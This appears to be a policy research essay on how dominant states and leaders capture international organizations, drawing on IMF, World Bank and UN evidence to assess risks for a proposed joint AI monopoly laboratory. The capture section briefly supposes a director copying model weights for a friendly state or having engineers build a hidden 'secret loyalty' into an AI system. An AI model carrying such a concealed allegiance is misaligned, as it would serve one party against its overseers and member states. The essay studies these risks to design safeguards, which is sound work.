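# Capture of international organizations by dominant members: lessons for a joint AI monopoly

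## A single joint AI developer, and what capturing it would mean

A joint AI monopoly is a proposed arrangement in which several states jointly run one AI developer and forbid everyone else to build AI above an agreed limit of capability or computing power. No such body exists. Its supporters want to prevent dangerous AI without giving up advanced AI for good. The worry is that whoever controls the one permitted laboratory controls the technology, and that the member states may share this control more in the treaty than in practice. Existing international organizations have had similar trouble. In *Three Ways to Counter Undue Influence in Multilateral Institutions*, Ngaire Woods (2021) describes a constant tension in them between the most powerful members and the rest, and lists allegations of undue influence at the World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations.

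### The proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an early and strict version. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Under the proposal, one secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone may train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps in a training run. That is a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that European Union law sets for its category of models "with systemic risk" (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

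Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out the machines that almost all AI firms use, to refuse any training run above the limit. They would check one another's enforcement and deny AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that did not join or broke the rules. Because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, the limit would have to come down over time, so somebody must have the power to lower it.

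The paper does not settle who that would be. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside and give no voting rule, board or procedure for choosing a director. They suggest a site (a country like Singapore, on good terms with both the United States and China), and they make one remark about membership that matters a good deal for control. To reconcile openness with security, they would allow "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research", so most members would obey the ban without seeing much of the research.

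Miotti later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the advocacy group ControlAI, with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. In Phase 0, national laws and agencies would keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more powerful than people) for twenty years. Phase 1 would add international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo the ban. This phase includes the joint laboratory, GUARD, as part of a wider treaty system. Phase 2 covers the science needed to build powerful AI that humans can control.

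Other plans set different limits on AI development. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty draft by Bilge that reserves everything above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and prohibits anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP even there. Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, use a judgement of risk instead of a compute threshold, and add a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a mechanism for settling disputes. This is a fuller institutional structure than MAGIC's, but listing the bodies does not settle which would prevail in a dispute between them. Such gaps are common, and Maas and Villalobos (2023), who reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions in *International AI Institutions*, count the choice between consensus and majority voting among the questions still open.

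### Why anyone wants a monopoly

The main reason for a joint developer is to end the race between developers. Safety work takes time and reduces capability, and a system with more computing power and a direct connection to the internet is easier to sell than a cautious one. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the unsafe system therefore wins in a competitive market. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that today's leading developers treat each other as competitors, within and across borders, and that a unified project could shift the balance from building AI toward making it safe.

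A sole developer could also stop development. MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest in 2023, and look for safer designs of the same ability. If it could not show that they were safe, it would halt and wait for new evidence. A company that halted on its own would lose its customers to competitors. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a model might improve rapidly during training, so tests on the finished system may come too late, and someone with authority over the training run must be able to abort it.

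A trained model can also be stolen, because anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. One isolated site should be easier to guard than several companies' data centres. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists better security among the advantages of such a project. It adds the political advantage that no single country would end up controlling superintelligence, particularly if a coalition of democracies ran the project, since the partners would probably insist on checks and balances.

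This last argument holds only if the checks work. If one partner, or the director, quietly gains control, the monopoly creates the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent, with the other states' money and under their legal protection. Even someone who doesn't object to such a monopoly in principle could find this troubling.

### Nowhere else to go

Capture of an ordinary international organization does limited damage because the people harmed can often go elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes institutions milder than a monopoly, including an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. If one government took over that project, researchers could leave and the public could still buy AI from companies. However, the companies own the models and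 may not give the project enough access. A monopoly would solve this problem by owning the models itself, but it would also remove the alternative suppliers.

A single joint developer would make countries that use its AI more dependent on their supplier than they already are. Uppsala University (2026) describes the position of Sweden, which probably cannot sustain frontier AI development alone. If Sweden adopts foreign systems, their home states can restrict the service, hold back the best capabilities or steal data. If it does without them, it may fall irreversibly behind. A country in that position can at least choose between suppliers now, but it would lose that choice if only one developer were lawful. Whoever captured that developer could then punish governments that voted against its wishes just by giving them slower service or a slightly weaker model.

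Members of a joint AI monopoly would also lose the option of turning to another body. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) describe how powerful Western states, tired of losing votes to developing states in international organizations, turned to smaller and more flexible bodies such as transnational networks and public-private partnerships. Discontented members of the monopoly could not lawfully found a second laboratory. Their outside option, meaning what a state could get by leaving or never joining, would be a world without advanced AI.

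Leaving would be harder for some members than for others, however. Computing power, talent and data are concentrated in the United States and China. A small member that left MAGIC would lose its share of the benefits and, under the export controls, its supply of chips. A member with its own chips and engineers could credibly threaten to revive a national programme, even though the programme would be illegal, and the threat alone might win concessions. The ban that gives MAGIC its monopoly would therefore also strengthen the bargaining position of the few states best able to break it.

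A monopoly could also begin without a ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a partnership of companies and allied governments that could absorb the remaining private projects by getting the most advanced chips first. The United States would lead the partnership openly from the start. The paper concedes that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

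### Members, governing body, secretariat

States create a formal international organization by treaty. The treaty states the organization's purpose and sets up a governing body and a secretariat. Member states make decisions in the governing body (a board, council or assembly), and the secretariat (the permanent staff and its head) carries them out. Political scientists describe this as delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent because the agent has the time or skill for it, and then has to make sure the agent does that task rather than something it prefers.

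An international organization has a chain of such links. Citizens delegate to a government, the government to its representative on the board, the board to the director, and the director to the staff. At every link the agent knows more than the principal. The board is also a committee of principals who want different things, so a director can play them off against each other. In the same essay, Woods writes that too many countries send officials who serve brief terms, have little access to information and are easy to outmanoeuvre. She also describes the heads of these institutions as implicitly accountable to the leading powers, which is a different chain from the one in the treaty.

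In some international organizations, member states prepare and adopt all decisions themselves. Gehring and Urbanski (2022), in *Member-dominated international organizations as actors*, argue that even these organizations can act as something more than a meeting of their members. An AI laboratory could hardly run with member states making every decision. National delegates might approve a budget for a training run, but they could not choose the data, read the test results and watch for sabotage. The laboratory would also have a step of delegation that no international organization has had before, from its researchers to AI systems that do research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the board approve red lines on the authority of such systems and that oversight increase as they become better able to speed up the work.

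Members can influence an organization without going through its formal chain of authority. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* distinguishes formal influence, such as weighted votes (unequal shares, usually tied to what members pay), from informal channels, such as privileged access to the staff or a greater ability to assemble majorities. The political scientist Randall Stone calls unwritten rules and shared expectations that systematically modify the formal rules "informal governance". Research on bodies as different as the European Union and the West African community ECOWAS found that legal texts alone did not explain how they worked. Reading the treaty for a joint laboratory would therefore explain only part of how the laboratory works.

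### What counts as capture

The term "capture" comes from the theory of economic regulation, where it describes an agency that serves the firms it is supposed to regulate. Devaux (2018), in *Towards a legal theory of capture*, applied it to international organizations that involve businesses in making law. For a joint laboratory, capture by governments or by the laboratory's own managers is a more pressing concern. Capture here means the steady use of an organization for the private ends of one member or of its own leaders, against its stated purpose.

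"Private" needs explaining, because states rarely want things for purely selfish or purely generous reasons. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) models an organization that finances projects with two kinds of value: developmental value for the members at large and geopolitical value for the dominant state. Laboratory decisions would divide similarly. A cure for a disease has mostly public value, while an early copy of a model that can break into computer networks has mostly private value if it goes to one member's intelligence service.

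A state may legitimately influence an organization by persuading the others or by using its treaty votes in pursuit of the common purpose, so influence alone is not capture. Small states also have influence. *The power of the "weak" and international organizations* introduces a collection of research on the strategies by which seemingly weak states shape outcomes. Deadlock differs from capture in that members block each other and the organization serves nobody, although a state with a good outside option may be content with an idle laboratory. Incompetence also produces bad decisions, but one would expect its errors to favour no party consistently, whereas those produced by capture keep favouring the same one.

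Three invented cases show where the definition holds up and where it strains.

Suppose a member pays 40 per cent of the budget, holds 40 per cent of the votes and, with a few allies, wins a vote on the next research programme. The others accepted those voting shares when they joined, so this alone is influence rather than capture. If the same majority repeatedly gives that member's armed forces early access, against a treaty that promises equal benefits, it is capture, even if every vote follows the rules. Had the treaty openly granted early access, the others would have agreed to unfavourable terms and could not call it capture. The distinction therefore depends heavily on how the treaty words the laboratory's purpose, and a purpose as broad as "for the benefit of humanity" could justify almost anything.

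Suppose a staff member softens a report on a dangerous AI model because the model matters to the member state that pays the most, though nobody has asked her to. One softened report may be tact or timidity, but if staff across the secretariat do this habitually, it meets the definition of capture. An investigator who looked only for instructions from that state's government would find none. In the model of Malis and colleagues, the secretariat likewise biases its recommendations towards the dominant state, even though the two have different incentives.

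A hidden decision is harder to classify. A director who conceals something from the board has broken the chain of delegation, which is misconduct but not yet capture. Whether it becomes capture depends on whom the secret serves and whether the practice lasts. She may even be protecting a safety finding from a meddlesome government. But the board cannot tell these cases apart, and in an AI laboratory a single concealed act could have permanent effects. A director might copy the weights for a friendly state, or have engineers build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve a particular person or state. "Steady use" has to cover such acts, because the use continues after the act itself is over.

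### A state as captor, and the leaders as captors

If the director acts for her home government, one principal has taken over an agent that belongs to all of them, whereas if she acts for herself, none of the principals controls it. People who worry about a joint monopoly tend to think of the first danger, usually from Washington or Beijing, but a laboratory with the world's only advanced AI would also have unusual means of pursuing its own aims. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to a single signatory state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists both internal power grabs and theft as dangers to guard against.

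Long terms of office, independent funding and a ban on instructions from governments protect the staff from a domineering member, but they also protect a domineering director from the members. Close supervision by governments restrains the director but leaves the staff more exposed to a domineering member. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* tries to escape this dilemma by letting one international body control the relevant computing power while states keep collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, the means to intervene alone. These powers would check the body's leaders, but they would also give the strongest states something to threaten with.

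In practice the two forms may mix, because a director who wants a second term needs a government's backing and can grant that government favours in return.

### Routes and evidence

Either captor needs some leverage over the organization. Money is the most familiar kind, since a large contributor can delay its payments or restrict them to its own purposes. Staff matter through nationality, promotion and secondment, in which a government lends the organization an employee whom it usually expects back. Location gives the host state power over the land, the electricity supply and visas. One member can have an information advantage if its citizens run the servers or if only its experts understand the test results. Votes are the most visible kind of leverage, so they are probably the easiest for other members to police.

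The evidence on these routes is uneven. Statistics can show that hundreds of decisions tend to favour a dominant member, for example through better loan terms for its friends, but they seldom show how this happened, and something else may explain part of the pattern. A leaked document can show the mechanism in a single case, but not how common it is. Leaks and official inquiries also over-represent people who got caught. Budget records show precisely who paid late and what conditions came with the money, but the effect of that pressure has to be inferred. Personnel records make it easy to count staff by nationality, but their loyalty is hard to measure.

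Legal disputes establish what a host state is allowed to do and sometimes what it did, although quarrels settled quietly leave little trace. Institutional histories can follow a slow change of purpose over decades, but each case has many rival explanations. An auditor's clean report may mean that nothing was wrong or that the auditor never saw the relevant files. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about votes, money and expertise, but cannot by themselves establish that those assumptions hold for any real organization.

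The case for capture is much stronger when two kinds of evidence agree, such as a statistical pattern and an inquiry showing that officials produced it. But evidence from existing organizations does not automatically apply to a joint AI monopoly. The IMF, the World Bank and the WHO developed while dissatisfied members could turn to other bodies, and some of the restraint that powerful states have shown in them may have depended on that.

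## Statistical studies of IMF and World Bank lending

For more than two decades, economists and political scientists have tested whether the United States steers lending by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The IMF lends to governments in financial crisis, and the World Bank lends for development. Both attach conditions to many of their loans, requiring the borrower to make policy changes such as a tax reform or a new law. Both also record each loan's recipient, size and terms, so researchers can compare hundreds of decisions and look for favouritism towards countries friendly to the United States.

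A simple comparison can mislead, because countries friendly with the United States may also trade more or have policies that any cautious lender would reward. Researchers therefore looked for something that temporarily makes a country politically valuable without affecting its economy.

### A seat on the Security Council

The UN Security Council has five permanent members with a veto, including the United States, and ten seats that rotate among the other states in two-year terms. A country that takes one of the ten gains a vote that the great powers care about, then loses it two years later. If the country's loans improve during its term and then fall back, changes in its economy are probably not the reason.

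As an equation, the comparison looks like this:

y(i, t) = β · S(i, t) + γ · X(i, t) + α(i) + ε(i, t)

Here y is what country i receives in year t. S is 1 if the country sits on the council that year and 0 otherwise, X is measured circumstances such as income and population, and ε is everything the model leaves out. The "country fixed effect" α(i) gives each country its own baseline, which absorbs permanent features such as location, so β comes from comparing each country with itself in other years.

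Kuziemko and Werker (2006) made this comparison for foreign aid in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* When a country joined the council, its aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent and its aid from the UN by 8 per cent. The rise was larger in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more. Kuziemko and Werker judged a year's importance by the number of New York Times stories about the council, according to Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006). Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* reports that aid to developing countries with a seat rose by 166 per cent in the council's busiest periods and fell to its old level as soon as the term ended. The immediate drop makes it unlikely that aid rose merely because donors had come to know the country better.

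Most of this is not capture, because a government that buys votes with its own aid budget may be corrupting the Security Council but has not taken over an aid organization. The 8 per cent matters more here because that money belonged to the UN. It seems to have come mainly through UNICEF, the UN children's fund, over which the United States has historically had great control.

One weakness of this design is that states compete for these seats, so a government that wins election to the council may already have been courting the great powers. *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board* (Luongo 2025) raises the same problem about elected seats on the IMF's board, where a country's power, needs or alignments may help determine who gets one. The best answer to this objection is that aid drops when the term ends, since a government would not normally stop courting the great powers on the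 day it leaves the council.

### The same test on loans

*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) applied the design to the IMF, with data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. It found that temporary council members were more likely than other states to take part in an IMF programme, even after allowing for economic, political and country-specific factors. It also found some evidence that council members' programmes contained fewer conditions. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland later put that reduction at 30 per cent. They also found that a council seat brings a country more World Bank projects. Clark and Dolan (2020) report these later results in the literature review of *Pleasing the Principal*.

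*Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) compares how states voted in the UN Security Council between 1960 and 2015 with the American aid and IMF loans they received. Allies that voted with the United States got more American aid. Less closely allied states that voted the same way got IMF loans, and members that voted against the United States got neither. An IMF loan looks like a technical decision, so the United States can use one to reward a government it would rather not pay openly. This depends on the IMF's reputation for neutrality. Routine favours would destroy that reputation, so a dominant member has some reason to ration them.

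A seat on the lender's own board should be valuable too. According to Clark and Dolan, Kaja and Werker found that countries on the World Bank's board receive more money from the Bank. But ambitious or needy governments may try harder to get onto the board, which would inflate the apparent benefit. In their own study, Clark and Dolan found no effect of a board seat on loan conditions.

Luongo avoided this problem in a study of the IMF. Its executive board, which approves loans, had 24 seats in the years he studied. Two belonged to groups of African states that rotate the seat among their members in a fixed order, so neither effort nor need decides who holds it. Countries whose turn had come faced about four *more* conditions than the others. Luongo argues that these countries wanted the extra conditions. They were concentrated in labour rules that weaken unions and in measures that make a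 programme more popular, both of which protect a government from protest at home. Demands for spending cuts and liberalization did not rise significantly.

The seat also seems to make it more likely that a country's representative takes part in its loan negotiations. IMF board directors took part in 10 of 19 negotiations when the borrower held one of these African seats, against 34 of 196 when it did not. The sample of 19 is small, but Edwin Mtei, a former Tanzanian finance minister who sat on the board, describes something similar in his memoir. He writes that he could attend properly to his wider duties only after Tanzania's own programme had gone through. Small states also appear able to sway an organization in their favour, at least on their own loans.

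A lender can also do a favour by paying quickly. Clark and Dolan cite work by Kersting and Kilby showing that World Bank loans pay out faster before elections in countries aligned with the United States, and other work that finds a similar tilt in the Bank's project ratings. Kersting and Kilby have also studied supplemental loans, which add money to an existing operation. Research on conditions can miss these loans. Clark and Dolan found 22 without conditions in the database they used, and excluded them as a different kind of loan. That is reasonable for a study of conditions, but staff who wanted to help a friendly government quickly might well have used such loans.

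### Fewer conditions and no bargain

Clark and Dolan examined the World Bank's loans for general budget support from 2005 to 2018. The borrower has to complete the conditions, called "prior actions", before the board approves the loan. A short list of prior actions therefore means that the Bank asked for less, whereas with older loans it was hard to tell easy terms from lax enforcement. Clark and Dolan counted the prior actions in 595 loans and the policy areas those actions covered.

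They measured political closeness using votes in the UN General Assembly, where all member states vote on resolutions. A statistical model places every country on a scale according to its voting record. A shorter distance between a country's position, or "ideal point", and that of the United States indicates closer political alignment. Clark and Dolan focused on the votes that American officials class as important.

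When a country's position moved one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) further from that of the United States, its loans had about 5 per cent more conditions, covering about 10 per cent more policy areas. Between the closest and most distant positions in the data, the difference was about 30 per cent in conditions and 60 per cent in policy areas. On a loan with eight conditions, 5 per cent is less than half a condition and 30 per cent is two or three. The smaller figures are probably the better guide in practice, because the model compares each country with itself over time and hardly any country moves from one extreme to the other.

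Conditions for countries closer to the United States also used words such as "published" and "management" more often, which suggest paperwork and planning, while conditions for other countries used "law" and "budget" more often. Clark and Dolan show this only with word clouds, which illustrate the pattern but don't really test it.

Clark and Dolan found no sign that borrowers had bargained for easier terms. Countries on the Security Council have the most to trade, yet they had nearly as many conditions as other borrowers. The estimate is about 2 per cent fewer, and its margin of error allows for a reduction of perhaps 10 per cent, well short of the 30 per cent at the IMF. Council members got no reduction in World Bank conditions even when they had no IMF programme running, which counts against the explanation that governments save their bargaining power for the IMF, whose conditions hurt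 more. The officials whom Clark and Dolan interviewed could not recall a request to weaken a loan's conditions.

Clark and Dolan concluded that World Bank staff adjust loan conditions to suit the United States without being told to. They suggest that staff try to speed up loans to borrowers the United States values, which means requiring fewer reforms. Staff add conditions to loans for borrowers Washington distrusts, because American officials are more likely to inspect those loans.

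World Bank staff have good reasons to consider what the US government wants. The Bank's fund for the poorest countries depends on pledges that donors renew every three years, and the United States is the Bank's largest shareholder. Congress receives an annual briefing on how countries vote at the UN. American law also requires the US director on the Bank's board to oppose certain kinds of loan. The director's vote alone cannot block a loan, but management has tended not to bring such loans to the board. Staff may follow US preferences even if they aren't worried about their careers, because those who work in Washington, many of them American, may simply share the American view of which governments are responsible. Clark and Dolan think career concerns and shared views both influence staff and probably strengthen each other.

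If the pattern is real, it resembles routinely softening reports for the member that pays the most, and in a bank meant to promote development, it comes close to capture.

The direct evidence for the mechanism is thin, though. Clark and Dolan infer it largely from finding no bargains. Their interviewees were surprised by the main result and struggled to explain it, which Clark and Dolan take as a sign that the influence is indirect or unconscious. But the interviewees would also be surprised if there were little influence to notice. The result for the number of conditions is fragile. It disappears when Clark and Dolan drop loans with missing background data, which removes over 40 per cent of the sample, or when they give each year its own baseline. The result for the number of policy areas holds under both changes.

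### Paying, voting and receiving

Formal voting power alone cannot explain these patterns. Copelovitch and Powers (2021) point out in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* that the United States has 16.77 per cent of the votes at the IMF. This lets it block constitutional changes, which need 85 per cent, but a loan needs only a simple majority, and the board usually decides without a vote. The United States therefore cannot force a loan through or stop one on its own. However, other rich countries often share its interests, and together they have many votes.

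*The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) uses data on contributions, votes and spending for more than sixty international organizations between 1920 and 2024. At the IMF, a country's votes depend mostly on how much it pays in. A vote costs every country about the same amount, so it costs a poor country far more relative to its income. To acquire 1 per cent of the votes, countries in the poorest fifth must pay about 26 times as large a share of GDP as those in the richest fifth. High-income countries hold around 70 per cent of the votes, and the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) holds about 41 per cent.

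Sweden had a similar arrangement from 1865 to 1911. Its voters had votes in proportion to their taxes, property and income, and in some municipalities one person controlled more than half of the votes. Economists studying international cooperation have more often worried that large members end up paying for small ones, following Mancur Olson's argument. But Druschke and Nievas find that rich countries can pay less relative to their economies and still keep control.

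They then ranked developing countries by the number of cooperation agreements each had signed with the G7 over the preceding five years and called the top quarter aligned. Aligned countries received around 70 per cent of the World Bank's ordinary loans (those outside its fund for the poorest), although they had only 52 per cent of the developing world's population and 48 per cent of its GDP. At the IMF they received 67 per cent of lending, against 6 per cent of population and 3 per cent of GDP. The gap is much wider at the IMF, but population is a poor yardstick there because the IMF lends to countries in trouble, and a few very large rescues can dominate its total.

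At the UN, where votes depend much less on money, only about 20 per cent of funds went to countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council, close to those countries' share of population and GDP. The comparison suggests that voting rules affect where money goes, but the dominant members also differ. The permanent members include Russia and China, which often oppose the G7, and rivals would find it harder to steer money to shared allies under any voting rule. Druschke and Nievas also note that the veto keeps the UN from being fully democratic.

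The association between G7 alignment and lending may not be causal. Countries may move closer to the G7 because they expect money, or the lenders may reward something else that aligned countries have in common. To reduce this problem, Druschke and Nievas compared countries with themselves over time and used changes of government after elections as a source of sudden shifts in alignment. The association held up, but they still describe it as a systematic pattern rather than a strictly causal effect.

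They treat a recent episode in Argentina with the same caution. In September 2025 President Javier Milei's party lost a local election and financial markets reacted badly. On 22 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called Argentina an important strategic partner. On 23 September President Trump added his support and the World Bank announced that it would speed up its programme for Argentina. The IMF's managing director signalled support soon afterwards. The two lenders appear to have followed the United States, their dominant member, but Argentina also needed help that week, so they might have acted anyway.

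### How much depends on the yardstick

Nearly all of this research needs a measure of how close a country is to the United States, and most of it uses UN votes. Copelovitch and Powers think this is a mistake. A General Assembly vote binds nobody, the list of resolutions changes from year to year, and two states can agree on a resolution without mattering much to each other. Treaties and memberships of international organizations are longer commitments. Copelovitch and Powers therefore ran the same models of IMF lending with several different measures, using data on up to 159 countries from 1974 to 2014. The table shows what happened on each measure when a country moved one standard deviation further from the United States.

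| Measure of closeness | Chance of a new IMF programme | Size of the programme | Conditions (weighted count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the UN General Assembly | down about 3.5 percentage points | no clear change | up about 10 |
| Treaties joined | up about 6 percentage points | up about 60% | up about 10 |
| International organizations joined | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
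| Only organizations with powers to settle disputes or coerce states | no clear change | no clear change | up about 26 |

If the IMF favoured countries politically close to the United States, more distant countries should get fewer and smaller programmes, with more conditions. When distance is measured by treaties, more distant countries instead got more and larger programmes. Only the results for conditions mostly fit the pattern of favouritism.

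Even there, the United States may not be the only state with influence. Copelovitch and Powers repeated each model with a country's average distance from the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain). For treaties, and for the organizations with coercive powers, this average predicted conditions about as well as distance from the United States alone. The five countries' interests overlap so much that researchers can seldom separate them in the data. When those interests diverge, the United States does not always get its way. In 1989 the American government strongly supported increasing a loan to Mexico, but British and German opposition delayed the increase.

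This conference paper does not settle the matter. It favours treaties as a measure because they reflect economic interests, but favours may follow diplomatic interests instead. Its results for council seats, which do not depend on any measure of closeness, are stronger evidence against part of the older work but more consistent with the rest. A seat made no difference to a country's chance of starting an IMF programme or to the programme's size. In most versions of the model, countries with a seat had about nine fewer conditions on the weighted count, although the difference was smaller and statistically uncertain in the versions that used treaties. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland had found that council members participated more in programmes, using data for a longer period that began in 1951. Both sets of data support the finding that council members received fewer conditions.

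The number of conditions is also a questionable measure of how demanding a loan is. A 2017 World Bank loan to Serbia had one condition, that the government invite public bids for at least twenty companies due for privatization. A 2014 loan to Argentina had more than sixty conditions, many as vague as "progress in strengthening the regulatory framework". Counting conditions would rank Argentina's loan as the more demanding of the two, which seems wrong.

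A computer can score the wording instead. It learns from the loan documents which words appear in similar contexts, then rates words by their similarity to a list that people have marked as demanding or lenient. For 3,641 World Bank loan agreements signed between 1995 and 2021, the scores are not systematically related to the number of conditions. Neither UN voting nor a seat on the Security Council predicts how demanding a loan's wording is. The wording is stricter in larger loans and in loans to governments with working-class support, which the Bank may expect to resist its advice. It is laxer in loans that the Bank approves in the last quarter of its financial year, presumably because staff need to spend the budget. But when the same models predict the number of conditions instead of the wording score, countries friendly to the United States again receive fewer conditions.

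Both results can be true. Staff might shorten the list of conditions for a favoured borrower but word the remaining ones in the Bank's usual way. The reduction would then help the borrower less than the count suggests. A word score is also a rough measure and could easily miss rare interventions in important cases.

Cormier and Manger, in *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality*, found a similar pattern in the topics of loan conditions. Across more than 20,000 conditions from 1989 to 2015, the topics depended heavily on the year of the loan and hardly at all on the borrower, except that the poorest countries got a somewhat different mix. The Bank periodically revises its view of development and applies the new view to nearly all borrowers. This leaves limited room for favours to particular countries, although a dominant member could still influence the general view.

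Oriola and Saadaoui (2026), in *Geopolitical Alignment and the Catalytic Effects of International Financial Institution Lending*, studied how the currencies of temporary council members moved after the IMF approved a loan. The currency tended to do better if the country was aligned with the United States and worse if it was aligned with Russia. Investors may have expected the United States to make sure that programmes in aligned countries worked, since expecting soft terms might have made them less impressed by the loans. Both results are only marginally robust, and they concern reactions to loans rather than who gets them.

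On balance, there is real evidence of favouritism, but it is less consistent than is often assumed. It is strongest for the number of loan conditions and weakest for whether a country gets an IMF programme and how large the programme is. Any favouritism may also reflect the interests of a group of rich states as much as those of the United States alone.

### Who would get access to a joint laboratory's models

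A joint AI laboratory would have to make similar decisions about its members: which models each may use, how soon, with how much computing power and under what restrictions. Evidence from lending suggests that favouritism is more likely to appear in these terms than in outright refusals, which would cause a scandal. One member might get through its security review in two weeks while another waits three months, or receive a licence without the usual clause on military use. Other members would need to see the full terms to notice, since counting licences or restrictions could be as misleading as counting loan conditions.

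Staff anticipating a dominant member's wishes is the pattern that would probably carry over most easily to a joint AI laboratory. It requires only a member that pays a large share of the budget, employees who know what that member wants, and some discretion over individual cases. A rule against taking instructions from governments would do little to prevent it, because nobody gives an instruction. Standard terms for all members, with written reasons for each exception, would at least leave staff less discretion. The link between money and votes could also carry over if the laboratory sold voting shares as the IMF does, since the richest members would again be able to buy control cheaply.

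The size of these effects is a poor guide to the harm that bias could do in a joint AI laboratory. Attaching half a condition too few to a loan does far less harm to other countries than granting early access to a dangerous model even once might. An average bias of 5 per cent would be tolerable in a lender but might not be in the laboratory, depending on which decisions it affected.

Statistics would also be slow to expose the problem. Clark and Dolan needed 595 loans over fourteen years to detect a small effect, and the result was fragile. A laboratory that reviewed the access of each of its thirty members once a year would take about twenty years to make as many decisions, and its first models would be obsolete long before then. Rotating some board seats in a fixed order, as the African groups at the IMF do, would make the value of a seat easier to measure but would not produce the data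 any sooner. None of these methods can detect access that nobody recorded.

The United States also needs to pressure the IMF less than it would need to pressure a joint AI monopoly. It can reward allies with its own aid, and its central bank can lend dollars directly to other central banks in a crisis. Copelovitch and Powers argue that these alternatives limit American power inside the IMF, because the other members expect the United States to use them first. Under a joint AI monopoly, no state could lawfully offer an ally its own advanced model, so every such favour would have to come from the monopoly's laboratory.

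Finally, these studies measure what a dominant member obtains for friendly countries and provide almost no evidence about what it takes for itself, because the United States does not borrow from the World Bank and is unlikely to need an IMF loan. In contrast, the United States would probably be one of the laboratory's largest users.

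## Budget records: arrears, earmarked money and withdrawal threats

Financial pressure is easier to trace than favouritism in lending. A member can apply it by paying late, restricting how the organization may use the money, or threatening to leave. The United States has done all three at the United Nations and its agencies, usually as their largest contributor.

### The price of a vote

UN members must pay assessed contributions, or dues. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025), a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two full years. The Assembly can waive this penalty if the member fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

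A UN member keeps its vote as long as it owes less than twice its yearly share of the budget. No member's share of the regular budget, which pays for most of the UN's permanent staff, may exceed 22 per cent. The largest payer can therefore owe almost 44 per cent of a year's budget without losing its vote. It would reach that limit after about two years of paying nothing, and the UN would be short 22 per cent of its regular budget each year.

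The actual calculation of when a member loses its vote also includes dues for peacekeeping and the international tribunals, according to a post on the blog casquebleu, *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025). *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (Schaefer, 2026), testimony to Congress by an advocate of using American money as leverage, puts American dues for 2026 at about $759 million for the regular budget and $1.4 billion for peacekeeping. At that rate, the United States can owe about $4.3 billion before it loses its vote. Liberia, one of the countries with the lowest dues, is charged just under $40,000 a year and would lose its vote if it owed about $80,000.

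A state can use this allowance only once. When its debt is just under the limit, it has to pay roughly a full year's dues every year to stay below it. But it never has to repay the old debt, so it can keep offering repayment in exchange for concessions.

The penalty is also milder for the most powerful members. Article 19 does not apply to the Security Council, so the United States would keep its veto even if it lost its vote in the Assembly. Most other members have no seat on the council and would lose their main vote at the UN. Nine countries had no Assembly vote in February 2026, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). Venezuela, one of the nine, was $38 million in arrears to the regular budget. The United States owed that budget nearly $2.2 billion in overdue and current dues but could still vote, according to The Spokesman-Review's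 *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*.

### The UN's cash in 2026

*UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* (Massoud, 2026) reports that members owed the UN's regular budget a record $1.56 billion at the end of 2025, and that the UN had collected only 76.7 per cent of that year's dues. It also cites a UN official's estimate that the United States accounted for about 95 per cent of the debt. The UN may not borrow from banks. When money is short, it slows spending and pays essentials first, mainly salaries, which take up about 70 per cent of the regular budget.

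An old financial rule made this worse by requiring the UN to credit members, against their future dues, with any part of the budget it had not spent, even if it had never received the money. Suppose the Assembly approves a budget of 100, members pay 77 and the UN spends 77. The rule treated the other 23 as unspent, so the UN had to credit members with 23 that it did not have. Any increase in the amount a large member withheld therefore reduced what the UN could collect later.

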